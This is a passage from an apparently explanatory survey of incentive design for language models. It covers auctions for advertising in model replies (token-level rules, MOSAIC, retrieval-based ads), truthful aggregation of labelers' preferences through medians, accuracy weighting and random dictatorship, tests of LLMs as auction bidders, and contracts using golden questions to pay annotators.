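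The log-linear rule is not monotone. Suppose two advertisers want probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for three tokens. If either were the only bidder, the first token would get the 0.5 they both want. With equal bids, the log-linear rule gives it 0.556, because one advertiser wants a low probability for the second token and the other wants a low probability for the third. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero therefore moves the first token's probability away from the value it wants. So the second-price payments do not apply to the log-linear rule, which is the combining rule that corresponds to RLHF.

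The paper's demonstrations used a customised version of Google's Bard, with an added instruction standing in for each advertiser's model. For an invented airline and resort, the bid-weighted average produced joint advertisements when the airline's share of the total bids was between 0.4 and 0.75. The log-linear rule did so only at 0.45 and 0.5. With two competing invented hotels, each text promoted one brand, but when the bids were nearly equal, the average produced hotel names that belonged to neither advertiser, such as "Gamma Resort". Some texts also offered discounts that no instruction had mentioned. Each setting was sampled only once, so the results show that the method can produce readable text but give little evidence of how often it does.

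### What the token auction leaves open

The payments discourage dishonest bids, but nothing stops an advertiser from submitting a dishonest language model. In the example, the airline could replace its model with one that always writes "flight". If it also cuts its bid from 2 to 0.91, the probability of "flight" stays at 0.633 and its expected payment drops from 0.216 to 0.119. The airline gets the same result for just over half the price, so it benefits from lying whatever its preferences are.

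Dütting and colleagues assume that the provider knows each advertiser's true model. They argue that an advertiser could hardly manipulate individual token probabilities to get better finished text, which is plausible for fine adjustments. But their demonstrations create an advertiser's model from a written instruction, and an advertiser could exaggerate by writing a more insistent one. The assumption is safer if the provider builds the models itself.

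Soumalias and colleagues raise this objection and two others. An advertiser may pay for most of a sentence, such as "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via", and then lose the auction for the token that would have been its name. Its spending also grows with the length of the reply, even if a longer reply is worth no more to it.

### Choosing among whole replies

The mechanism that Soumalias and colleagues propose, called MOSAIC, avoids these problems by working with finished replies. The provider generates a batch of candidates, and each advertiser gives every candidate a score. The provider then draws one candidate, with probabilities proportional to

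(reference probability / generator probability) × exp(sum of scores / λ).

The reference probability is how likely the user-oriented reference model was to write that reply, and the generator probability is how likely the model that wrote the candidates was to write it. As before, λ sets how closely the provider keeps to the reference model.

Each advertiser pays λ times the KL divergence of this lottery from the lottery that would have resulted if that advertiser had scored every candidate at zero. Soumalias and colleagues derive the payment from a general theory of truthful rules. They reject VCG for this setting because nobody can find the ideal distribution over all possible replies. Yet their payment has the same form as the externality payment for training, applied to lotteries over the candidates. If two equally weighted candidates get the scores of A and B in the running example,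 the first advertiser pays 0.031, the same as group 1.

The provider picks the exact optimum among all lotteries over the candidate replies, just as it would from a fixed menu of trained models. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for any number of candidates, and a poor batch makes the reply worse without weakening the incentive to be honest. *LLM-Auction* instead trains the model itself to respond to bids, and it satisfies its incentive conditions only approximately.

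The guarantee holds on average over the final draw. What an advertiser owes depends on the scores, not on which candidate the provider draws, so an advertiser can pay for a reply that leaves it out. Registering under two names also remains profitable, for the same reason as in training.

### What more candidates buy

More candidates bring the lottery closer to the distribution that ideal training would have produced, but a reference model seldom mentions any particular brand. Suppose it names a certain hotel in one reply out of 1,000, and the hotel scores those replies 5 points higher than the rest. With λ = 1 and no other advertisers, the ideal distribution would name the hotel about 13% of the time. But a batch of 20 replies from the reference model has only a 2% chance of containing the hotel's name, so the hotel usually has nothing to bid for.

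Soumalias and colleagues therefore put short descriptions of the advertisers into the prompt that generates the candidates. If half the candidates now name the hotel, the ratio of probabilities in the formula corrects for the excess. With ten candidates of each kind, the hotel's chance is again 13%. The advertisers supply the descriptions, so the provider has to check them. Otherwise an advertiser could influence the batch without paying.

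The calculation requires only scores and the probabilities of finished replies, so the provider can run it through an interface that returns those probabilities, without access to anyone's model weights. An advertiser can submit a language model instead of scores. The advertiser's score for a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the advertiser's model and its probability under the reference model. This leaves out a constant for each prompt, but adding the same constant to all of an advertiser's scores changes neither the lottery nor the advertiser's payment.

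The scale of the scores matters because payments depend on how much money a reply is worth to each advertiser, and probabilities show only which replies an advertiser's model favours. Soumalias and colleagues set one unit of log-probability equal to one unit of reward for every advertiser. In a real auction, each advertiser would need to state its own conversion rate.

Such a score is negative whenever the advertiser's model assigns a reply a lower probability than the reference model does. An honest advertiser can therefore have negative utility, for example when every candidate reply praises a competitor. Soumalias and colleagues show that no fixed adjustment to the payment can prevent this without changing the lottery or losing truthfulness. They call their mechanism "almost" individually rational because an honest advertiser with no negative scores never has negative expected utility.

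### The experiments with sampled replies

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 invented user queries, each with two invented advertisers. They ran each query 25 times, for 1,250 runs. The reference model was Llama-2 7B, and the advertisers' models were the same model with an instruction to advertise.

They judged each reply by its log-probability under the ideal distribution. With advertiser descriptions in the prompt, four candidates gave a better result than 20 candidates without them, and 20 candidates nearly matched the estimated benchmark. Without descriptions, more candidates did not raise the advertisers' rewards. Runs with five and ten advertisers also needed about 20 candidates.

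This evidence matters because the theory offers little practical help. The general bound on the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of possible replies, and that number is enormous. The benchmark is rough because Soumalias and colleagues could not sample from the ideal distribution. They instead estimated what its replies would look like from the log-probabilities that the reference model gave its own replies. A good average score on this benchmark does not show that the mechanism gives each reply the right probability.

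The payment rule includes an adjustment that subtracts what an advertiser would have received by scoring everything at zero. Without it, every participant would get the same expected utility up to a fixed amount, and a VPN company, for example, could profit from joining an auction about music lessons. The adjustment raised the correlation between an advertiser's utility and its reward from 0.4 to 0.8. In the runs with advertiser descriptions, advertisers' average gain from participating was strongly negative without the adjustment and positive with it.

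Generating 20 candidates on one graphics processor took 60.5 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a single reply. A provider can shorten the wait by spreading the candidates over several processors, but it still pays for the extra computing. The auction's replies were also less useful to users than the reference model's own, although the experiments measured usefulness only by a reply's probability under the reference model. Nobody asked users what they thought of the replies, and no advertiser paid any money.

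### Auctions over retrieved advertisements

A provider can ask less of advertisers by letting them bid for a mention and leaving the wording to the language model. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) do this in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* by adapting retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their system looks up advertisements. For each segment of the reply, such as a paragraph, the provider chooses an advertisement with probability proportional to its bid times its estimated relevance.

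The provider multiplies each advertisement's bid, its relevance and a random factor together, and the advertisement with the highest product wins. The winner pays per click the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors. Every set of factors gives an ordinary second-price auction, so advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them.

If two equally relevant advertisements have bids of 2 and 1, the higher bidder wins two times in three and, when it wins, pays 0.65 per click on average. If a click is worth 2 to that bidder, an honest bid of 2 gives it an expected utility of 0.90, before scaling by the click rate, compared with 0.81 for a bid of 1 and 0.79 for a bid of 4.

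Each advertiser in this auction reports only what a click is worth, so it has no reward function to exaggerate. The provider has to estimate the rest. Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume that relevance scores are proportional to actual click rates, and that clicks in different segments add up without affecting each other. They also treat the advertising text as fixed, so the proof does not cover an advertiser that writes its text to inflate its relevance.

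The lottery gives up some value because the lower bidder wins a third of the time. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the lottery maximises a sum of the logarithms of the winning probabilities, each weighted by value and relevance. This measure heavily penalises shutting out any advertiser. In their experiments, auctioning segments one at a time raised more revenue, while choosing several advertisements at once kept the text closer to what the model would have written without them.

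Later designs add protection for the user or a finer measure of what an advertiser gets. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) lets ordinary content compete with the advertisements and derives a minimum price from it, so an advertisement appears only if it adds to total welfare. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), a bid of k buys k candidate replies, and an automated evaluator rates how likely a user is to engage with the advertisement. The pricing is truthful on average, but the evaluator's five-point ratings do not correspond to real click rates, so an advertiser paying for engagement has to trust the provider's scale.

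### Sources that want to be included

Websites that supply facts for a summary want exposure too, but a search engine cannot easily collect payments from the open web. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) use inclusion in the summary as the reward. Their method uses no bids or reported rewards. It assumes that authors want exposure and dislike effort, and is designed to make careful, honest writing the best way to be included.

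To score a source, the system drafts a summary from the other sources and splits it into claims, so the source cannot choose the claims on which it is tested. A language model determines whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. For each other source, the system calculates how often the two sources agree on the same claim, minus how often they agree when their answers come from different claims. The source's score is the average of these differences, and the system leaves out any source that scores below a threshold.

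Suppose half the claims are true, and two sources each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Their judgments match 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so the score is the difference, 0.18. A source that supports every claim matches the other source 50% of the time in both cases and scores zero. Honest reporting maximises a source's expected score if the other sources are informative on average and their errors are independent.

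Jiang and colleagues report better factual accuracy and more resistance to manipulation with their method than with majority-style methods. The method assumes that sources are independent, which is false if they copy the same false press release or if one operator runs many websites. It works for statements of fact but not for preferences.

### Do language models bid as the theory assumes?

Even when honesty is best, a participant has to recognise this and act on it. An advertiser could leave its bidding to a language model, which might make mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in standard laboratory auctions. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects, but the results are also relevant to models that bid for someone else.

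In the simplest auctions, three copies of a model competed for one item. Each copy knew its own value, drawn at random between 0 and 49, and was told to maximise its expected profit. The table gives the average distance between the bids and the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments.

| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction | Usual error in the second-price auction |
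| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 24.8 | 5.6 | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | Too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | Almost none |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | Too low |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid is below the item's value and depends on what the others bid. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all bid much closer to what theory predicts in the second-price auction, where the best bid is the item's value. This gives some support to truthful rules when the bidders are automated. Llama-3-8B bid badly in both auctions, so a truthful rule does not ensure that a weak model bids well. A model that bids too low in a second-price auction also loses some items it could have bought for less than their value.

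GPT-4o and Claude also bid more truthfully when the instructions described a sealed second-price bid as the price at which to drop out of a rising-price auction, even though the incentives were identical. Gemini did not improve, but it was already close to truthful. Advertisers that use a model to bid therefore have reason to test different ways of explaining the rules to it.

Most of these models are old as of October 2026. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly, but it may have recognised a textbook problem. In the rising-price auctions, it stated the best strategy outright and never completed the bidding procedure. The bidders in the table also had an exact value for a single item, whereas a bidder in MOSAIC would have to score whole replies under a payment rule that few textbooks cover.

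## Can honest reports be had without payments?

The payment rules for training and for single outputs charge participants whose reports influence the result. This suits hospitals and advertisers, who are buying something anyway, but few of the other people whose preferences shape language models. Chatbot users rate replies for free, and would probably stop if they were charged for each rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications", and Hao and Duan add that settling a small sum with a mobile user for every query is itself costly.

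The right charge for each person is also hard to measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much each person's participation changes every other person's welfare, the kind of effect that is summed in an externality payment. They made two sets of estimates, each from a different random half of everyone's recorded choices. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90 in a kidney allocation dataset with about 480 comparisons per person, but only 0.39 in a dataset of judgements on language model responses with about 57 comparisons per person. Adding up the effects on many people averages out some of this noise, but a person charged on such an estimate could still reasonably dispute it.

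Without money, the provider can only change the training rule itself, so that a false report no longer gets anyone a better model.

### The worst case for truthful rules

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that gets labelers to report honestly without payments can produce a model with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. Collecting more data does not prevent this.

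The proof uses one prompt with several possible responses and assumes that every labeler scores their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else close to 0. Each labeler's ranking then determines their scores, so even a training method that uses the strength of preferences acts as a voting rule that takes in rankings and returns a response. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, a voting rule that accepts every possible ranking and involves no randomness can be truthful only if one fixed voter always gets their way or the rule only ever chooses from a fixed pair of options.

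Dictatorial rules and rules that choose between a fixed pair of responses can both produce bad outcomes. Suppose five labelers each value responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and labeler 1 is the dictator. Labeler 1 likes response A best and B almost as much, while the other four like B best and A least. The rule picks A, which has a total value of about 1, although B has a total value of nearly 5. A rule with a fixed pair can do even worse if all five labelers want a third response.

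Choosing at random does not solve the problem. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a truthful rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictators, where one labeler decides the outcome, and fixed pairs, where only two preset responses can win. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favourite, which the others score near 0, but all of them score the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 4.95 in total, while a dictator would pick a favourite worth about 1. A fixed pair might include the compromise, but if enough responses could be the compromise, the lottery will almost never pick the right one.

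A randomly drawn dictator never does worse than this bound if scores are never negative and each annotator's favourite response scores 1. The chosen response then has a total score of at least 1, and no response can have a total above k. The externality payment avoids the loss altogether.

The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible outcomes, because voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences in a majority vote between two options. The more successful methods without payments all use this fact in some way.

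### Why a median resists exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians. They again assume that a labeler's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose one feature is brevity, and three labelers give it weights of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The mean and the median are both 0.1, so either would lead the provider to shorten replies.

The first labeler prefers long replies. If that labeler reports −3 instead of −0.4, the mean drops to −0.77 and the provider makes replies longer, but the median stays at 0.1. The labeler can move the median only by reporting a number above 0.1, which would raise it further from −0.4.

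A real provider doesn't see these weights and has to estimate them from comparisons. The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make the labeler's picks most probable.
2. Around each estimate, construct a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's reports.
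3. Take the median of each feature's weights, for every combination of weights that the confidence sets allow.
4. Score each possible model under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose each weight in the brevity example could be off by 0.15 in either direction. The median could then lie anywhere from −0.05 to 0.25. If a model's brevity can range from −1 to 1, the briefest model could score as low as −0.05 and the wordiest as low as −0.25, while a model in the middle is sure to score 0, so the provider picks the middle one. If the possible error were only 0.05, the median would be at least 0.05, and the provider would pick the briefest model. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so cutting the error to a third would take about nine times as much data.

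### The box assumption

Even with exact weights, the method is truthful only under an assumption about which models are possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features a model can have form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The provider can then set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others. It sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. Apart from ties, this is a majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature.

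Without the box, a labeler can play one feature off against another. Suppose that the provider treats the scores for two responses, A and B, as separate weights, and three labelers have these true scores:

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If all labelers report honestly, B wins. If labeler 1 claims that B is worth 0, B's median drops to 0.3 and A wins. The box assumption fails here because raising A's probability always lowers B's.

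In this case the provider can fix the problem by using a single feature, the gap between A and B. The labelers' gaps are 0.3, −0.3 and −0.1, so the median favours B, and labeler 1 cannot change that by exaggerating. This fix does not extend to three responses that differ in two features, because their possible averages form a triangle, which no change of features can turn into a box.

The proof of the lower bound depends on elections of this kind, where each response is its own feature and raising one lowers the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule these elections out by assuming a box. The assumption's fit to language models is doubtful, because a provider can hardly make replies both as brief as possible and as thorough as possible.

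### How much labelers can gain and how much welfare is lost

When the provider has to estimate the weights, honesty is only approximately best, because an estimation error can change the sign of a median. With high probability, a labeler can gain at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons say little about some of the models that training could produce. Most guarantees for RLHF require data that covers only the best model, but a liar might steer training towards any model, so this one requires data that covers them all. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

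If the labelers are honest, the average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best model only. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The second is the cost of estimation, and it grows with the number of labelers. Leaving aside the logarithms, doubling the number of labelers means that each needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, or eight times as many in total.

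The first term looks too optimistic because it comes from a lemma stating that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their mean for any distribution with thin tails. This is true of symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of labelers give brevity a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −0.9, the mean is −0.3, so long replies would be best, but the median stays at 0.1 however many labelers join. The provider then makes replies as brief as possible, and average welfare is −0.3 instead of 0.3. A median resists exaggeration because it depends little on how strongly people feel, but this lowers average welfare when a minority cares much more than the majority.

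### Earning influence through accuracy

Hao and Duan use reputation in place of payment. They presented the idea at the signal processing conference ICASSP in 2025 and extended it in May 2026. A platform asks workers factual questions over many rounds, such as whether a certain road is congested, and each worker answers with a probability. The platform takes a weighted average of these answers and uses it to fine-tune a language model. Later, it learns the true answers from a source such as road sensors, and updates each worker's weight:

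new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α is a small step size. All the weights fall over time, but those of accurate workers fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Hao and Duan assume that workers want as much weight as possible over all the rounds. Because the rule uses squared errors, they do best by reporting their true beliefs. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.40 from reporting 1.

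Other rules that look sensible fail this test. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets a weight of 1 for an answer within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The same worker, who believes the probability is 0.6, then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting that belief but 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hedge, a standard algorithm that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, also rewards exaggeration. With a step size of 1, a worker who believes that congestion is 80% likely does best in a single round by reporting about 90%. With a step size of 0.1, the best report is about 81%, so the flaw is minor when the steps are small.

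Their own rule also has a small gap, because the proof assumes that workers care about their own weight. A worker's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also changes with the other workers' errors, so a worker who wants the largest expected share can sometimes gain slightly by misreporting.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the platform's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single worker. With N workers and T rounds, they set α to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T) and prove that regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers, this limit is 60 over 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round, and about 600 over 50,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round.

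With a median, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If one of three workers is always right and the other two always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5. The platform then has a squared error of 0.25 in every round and never learns to rely on the worker who is always right.

Hao and Duan prove that regret also grows linearly under expectation-maximisation (EM) weighting, a common crowdsourcing method. It estimates the true answers from the workers' reports, rates the workers by how well they match those estimates, and repeats both steps, which rewards agreement with the majority. For example, if the platform starts by assuming that each of three workers is right 70% of the time, and two of them have said yes, it will rate the third as 93% likely to be right if they say yes and 30% likely if they say no, even if that worker knows the answer is no. Neither EM weighting nor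 the median uses the answers that arrive later, so part of the advantage of Hao and Duan's rule comes from having more information.

The rule tolerates some errors in those answers. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report moves by at most ε, and the average regret per round rises by at most 2ε. A better worker who joins late can also catch up. With five workers and 500 rounds, a newcomer whose average squared error is lower by 0.2 needs at most about 215 rounds to overtake a worker with ten times the weight.

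In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. In a variant where the platform could ask only one worker per round, the most accurate worker's chance of being asked was near 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. The reports came from a dataset of radio measurements, not from people with something to gain. Their rule had the highest win rate of the methods they compared, where a win is a test question that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. The win rate does not count questions that only the original model gets right, so it does not show how much overall accuracy improved.

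All of this depends on the truth being revealed later. If one hospital wants blunt warnings and another wants gentle ones, no later measurement will show which was right. Hao and Duan say that such verification is unavailable in generic crowdsourcing tasks, and cash bonuses for accuracy have the same problem. Using the majority's opinion as a substitute for the truth would reward conformity, as EM weighting does. The rule also gives nearly all the influence to one worker, which makes sense for questions of fact but is a strange way to settle a disagreement about values.

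### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues study truthful rules for preferences that nobody can check. They represent a model's future use as a collection of questions, each with two possible responses, and describe how the two responses differ by a list of features. The model's impact is

the average over all questions of (probability of the first response − 1/2) × feature difference.

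A model that picks every answer by coin toss has an impact of zero. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, so the provider can choose among possible impacts (the impact space) instead of among parameter settings.

In this space, a truthful rule always gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. With the externality payment, each person also faces a menu, but the options have prices. Without prices, the provider can protect other people only by leaving some options off the menu.

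One way to build such menus is voting by issues. For each question, the provider infers from a person's reported weights which response they prefer, and counts that as their vote. The provider can convert votes into probabilities in any way, as long as an extra vote never makes a response less likely and a response that everyone votes for is always chosen. Lying can only change the liar's own votes, and no such change makes the response they prefer more likely.

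Majority voting is one example, and random dictatorship is another. In random dictatorship, the provider draws a person for each question, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the answer that person prefers. In practice the provider can skip the draw, because a single model can give each person the same average welfare as the lottery would, either exactly or as closely as desired. As described earlier, ordinary RLHF can come close to the same lottery when annotators always pick the response they prefer.

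In the running example, a random dictatorship with equal chances gives A a probability of 1/2. Regularised welfare is then 1.450, compared with a maximum of 1.451. If a third group joins with the same scores as group 1, the probability of A becomes 2/3, and welfare is 2.210 out of a possible 2.220. A majority vote would always choose A, which lowers welfare to 1.707 because the model moves so far from its starting point. (Wojtowicz and colleagues do not include a penalty for this in their own measure of welfare.)

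Some classical theorems show that random dictatorship is the only truthful rule, but they assume a wider range of preferences than weighted sums of features allow. Majority voting is possible here because the model's behaviour consists of separate two-way choices, much as it does under the box assumption. If a prompt has three or more possible responses, random dictatorship can again be the only truthful rule.

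### Strong minorities

Voting by issues ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose that nine people score A at 1 and B at 0.9, while a tenth scores A at 0 and B at 1. The totals are 9 for A and 9.1 for B, so B is better. A random dictatorship that gives each person an equal chance of deciding selects A nine times in ten. Compared with a coin toss, this lowers expected total welfare by 0.04, whereas always selecting B would raise it by 0.05. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain.

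Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find such extreme patterns in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in these datasets, and it lost less where people agreed more. But some of the people who judged language model responses would have been worse off than with a coin toss. The researchers did not test whether people would understand that honesty was their best strategy.

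Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, which could protect the tenth person. But the provider would have to rely on people's own claims about how badly an outcome hurts them, which would again give people a reason to exaggerate.

### What the provider gets for charging

We can compare the rules using the same ten people. As in the running example, the initial model gives A and B equal probabilities and λ is 1. The valuations don't include payments.

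| Rule | Probability of A | Valuation of each of the nine | Valuation of the tenth person | Regularised welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Externality payment | 0.475 | 0.948 | 0.525 | 9.051 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 8.642 |
| Majority vote, or median of the gaps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 8.307 |

Charging lets the provider take a claim of strong preference seriously. The tenth person pays 0.122, about a hundred times as much as each of the other nine, and in return has far more influence on the model. Under the other two rules, anyone could claim a strong preference without paying, so the provider has to disregard such claims.

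Payments also let the provider ask groups how large they are. In a random dictatorship, a group would overstate its size if that raised its chance of being drawn, so the provider has to set the chances using information that the groups do not control. False names are a problem with or without payments, but in a vote that counts names, each false name adds influence without any payment.

Accuracy weighting can let workers express strong beliefs without charging them, because a worker who is confidently wrong is given less weight later. A provider could therefore use accuracy weighting for questions such as whether a drug warning is correct, and payments or votes for questions about tone. For hospitals that already sign contracts with the provider, payments lose the least welfare. For thousands of unpaid users, voting is easier to run, but the provider would need another way to find small groups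 that care far more than everyone else, because it could not identify them from the votes alone.

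## How should a provider choose and pay annotators who work for it?

The main risk in paying annotators for their labour is careless work, because an annotator on a flat fee earns the same for clicking at random as for reading the comparisons. The provider cannot see how carefully an annotator reads, how accurate the answers are, or the lowest pay the annotator would have accepted.

Economists treat unseen effort as a contract problem, in which one side chooses how hard to work and the other has to base pay on an imperfect sign of that effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator by a single number, the share of comparisons read carefully. The annotator reports a real preference on those and flips a coin on the rest. If careful reading always led to a definite answer, someone who is careful 80% of the time would get about one label in ten wrong, because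 about half of the coin flips on the other 20% would be wrong.

The provider has to check the labels themselves to find careless annotators. It can't identify these annotators from the finished model, because training mixes everyone's labels with data from other sources.

### Checking labels without an answer key

The usual way to check an annotator's work is to have an expert label a sample of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works well for photographs of cats and dogs but badly for preferences, because careful people disagree about which response is better. If 70% of careful readers prefer response A, and the expert is a typical careful reader, a careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who chooses at random.

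Liu, Wang and colleagues propose asking the annotator the same question twice instead, a technique they borrow from survey design. A careful annotator should usually give the same answer again, whatever other people think. In their model, the agreement rate for either check is

agreement rate = (1 + c × share of careful answers) / 2,

where c measures how much the check reveals. For the repeated question, c is 1 minus a small allowance for careful people who change their minds. For the expert check, c depends on how far the annotator's and the expert's preferences are from an even split, and in which direction.

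The next table applies the formula to three cases. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The figures are illustrations, not results from the paper.

| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
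| Expert, 70% of people prefer the same response | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Expert, 95% of people prefer the same response | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Repeated question, 2% allowance | 99.0% | 89.2% | 60 |

The paper's own estimates for expert checks are lower because they assume an ideal test, in which the true split of opinion on every question is known. Even so, three of the four preference datasets in the paper required between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. The fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner, required far fewer. An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred of them checked. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, although someone would then have to check the experts' labels.

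Repeated questions catch fewer bad annotators than the coin-flipping assumption suggests, because bad annotators can be consistent. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either will pass every time, as will someone who misunderstands the instructions in a consistent way. Shuffling the order of the responses catches people who always click on the left, but not people who follow a lazy rule about the text, such as picking the longer one. A conscientious annotator can also fail if they have no stable preference on a question.

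### A bonus for golden questions

Golden questions are questions with known answers that a provider mixes into the ordinary work. The provider can use them to detect annotators who always pick the longer response, as long as the longer response is wrong on some of them.

Suppose that the provider hides 10 golden questions in a job and pays a bonus for at least 8 correct answers. An annotator who makes an effort gets each one right with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't gets it right with probability 0.6. Their chances of passing are 0.930 and 0.167. Effort therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 0.763, and it is worth making only if

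0.763 × bonus > cost of effort,

so the bonus must exceed 1.31 times the cost. If reading carefully is a nuisance that the annotator would pay $10 to avoid, the bonus has to be a little over $13. The pass mark matters too. With a pass mark of 7, too many careless annotators get through and the bonus has to be 1.65 times the cost. With a pass mark of 10, careful annotators usually fail as well, and the figure rises to 2.92.

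This calculation assumes that the annotator has only two choices, but real annotators can also reduce their effort slightly. Suppose that accuracy can take any value from 0.6 to 0.9 and that the cost of effort rises in proportion. A bonus of 1.35 times the full cost is then enough to get the annotator to work, but only to an accuracy of about 0.86. Beyond that, the increase in the chance of passing is too small to justify the extra effort. To get an accuracy of 0.9, the provider has to offer 1.94 times the full cost.

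Both calculations assume that the provider knows how burdensome the annotator finds the effort, which it generally doesn't. If the bonus is too small to make careful reading worthwhile for an annotator, they will take the base pay and click at random.

### Bonus or pay per correct answer?

More golden questions make the test more accurate, but they also let the annotator judge more precisely how little work is enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a fixed pass mark, the annotator's chosen effort approaches the minimum as the number of questions grows. Careful annotators therefore still fail by chance more often than one would expect from an ordinary statistical test.

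This has a price for the provider, because people dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for it. Let the gap be the difference between what the provider gets from a contract and what it would get if it could observe effort directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that with n checks and the best possible bonus, the gap shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(I × n × log n),

where I is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one check reveals about effort. If pay instead rises in a straight line with the share of checks passed (a linear contract), the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(I × n), and no contract of any kind can do better than that rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to a quarter under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a bonus.

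Earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii found that bonuses close the gap exponentially fast and are the best contract. Their result differs because their workers choose from a short list of effort levels. More checks quickly make it easy to tell a diligent worker from an idle one, but never from one who is only very slightly less diligent.

The information I also explains why the method of checking matters for pay. Suppose that careful work on a share η of the comparisons costs an annotator $10 × η², and that the annotator would need $100 to take the job even without any effort. The provider wants η to be 0.9 and uses 25 checks and a linear contract. With repeated questions, it can pay $73.50 plus $36.70 times the share of consistent answers. With expert checks on questions where opinion splits 70 to 30, a careful annotator agrees with the expert only slightly more often than a careless one,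 so the provider has to pay much more for each agreement. That contract pays $225 times the share of agreements, minus $20.60. Both contracts pay $108.10 on average, but pay typically varies through luck by about $1.70 under the first and about $22 under the second.

An annotator who cared only about average pay would be indifferent between the two contracts, and a single check would be enough. This is the standard result for risk-neutral workers, but Liu, Wang and colleagues set it aside because most people aren't indifferent to a $22 gamble on a $108 job. Under the second contract, the annotator would also owe the provider money after a very bad run of checks, which few annotators would accept.

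The theorems describe how fast the gap shrinks when there are many checks, so they don't establish which contract is better with ten or twenty. Liu, Cai and colleagues prefer the bonus because the pass mark shows annotators what the provider expects and keeps their effort within a known distance of it. They have no similar guarantee for linear pay. Both teams assume the provider can work out how the annotator will respond to a contract. In simulations comparing contracts on real preference datasets, repeated questions generally beat expert checks and linear pay closes the gap faster than a bonus. However, the researchers chose the formulas for the annotators' costs and attitudes to risk.

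### Do golden questions work on real people?

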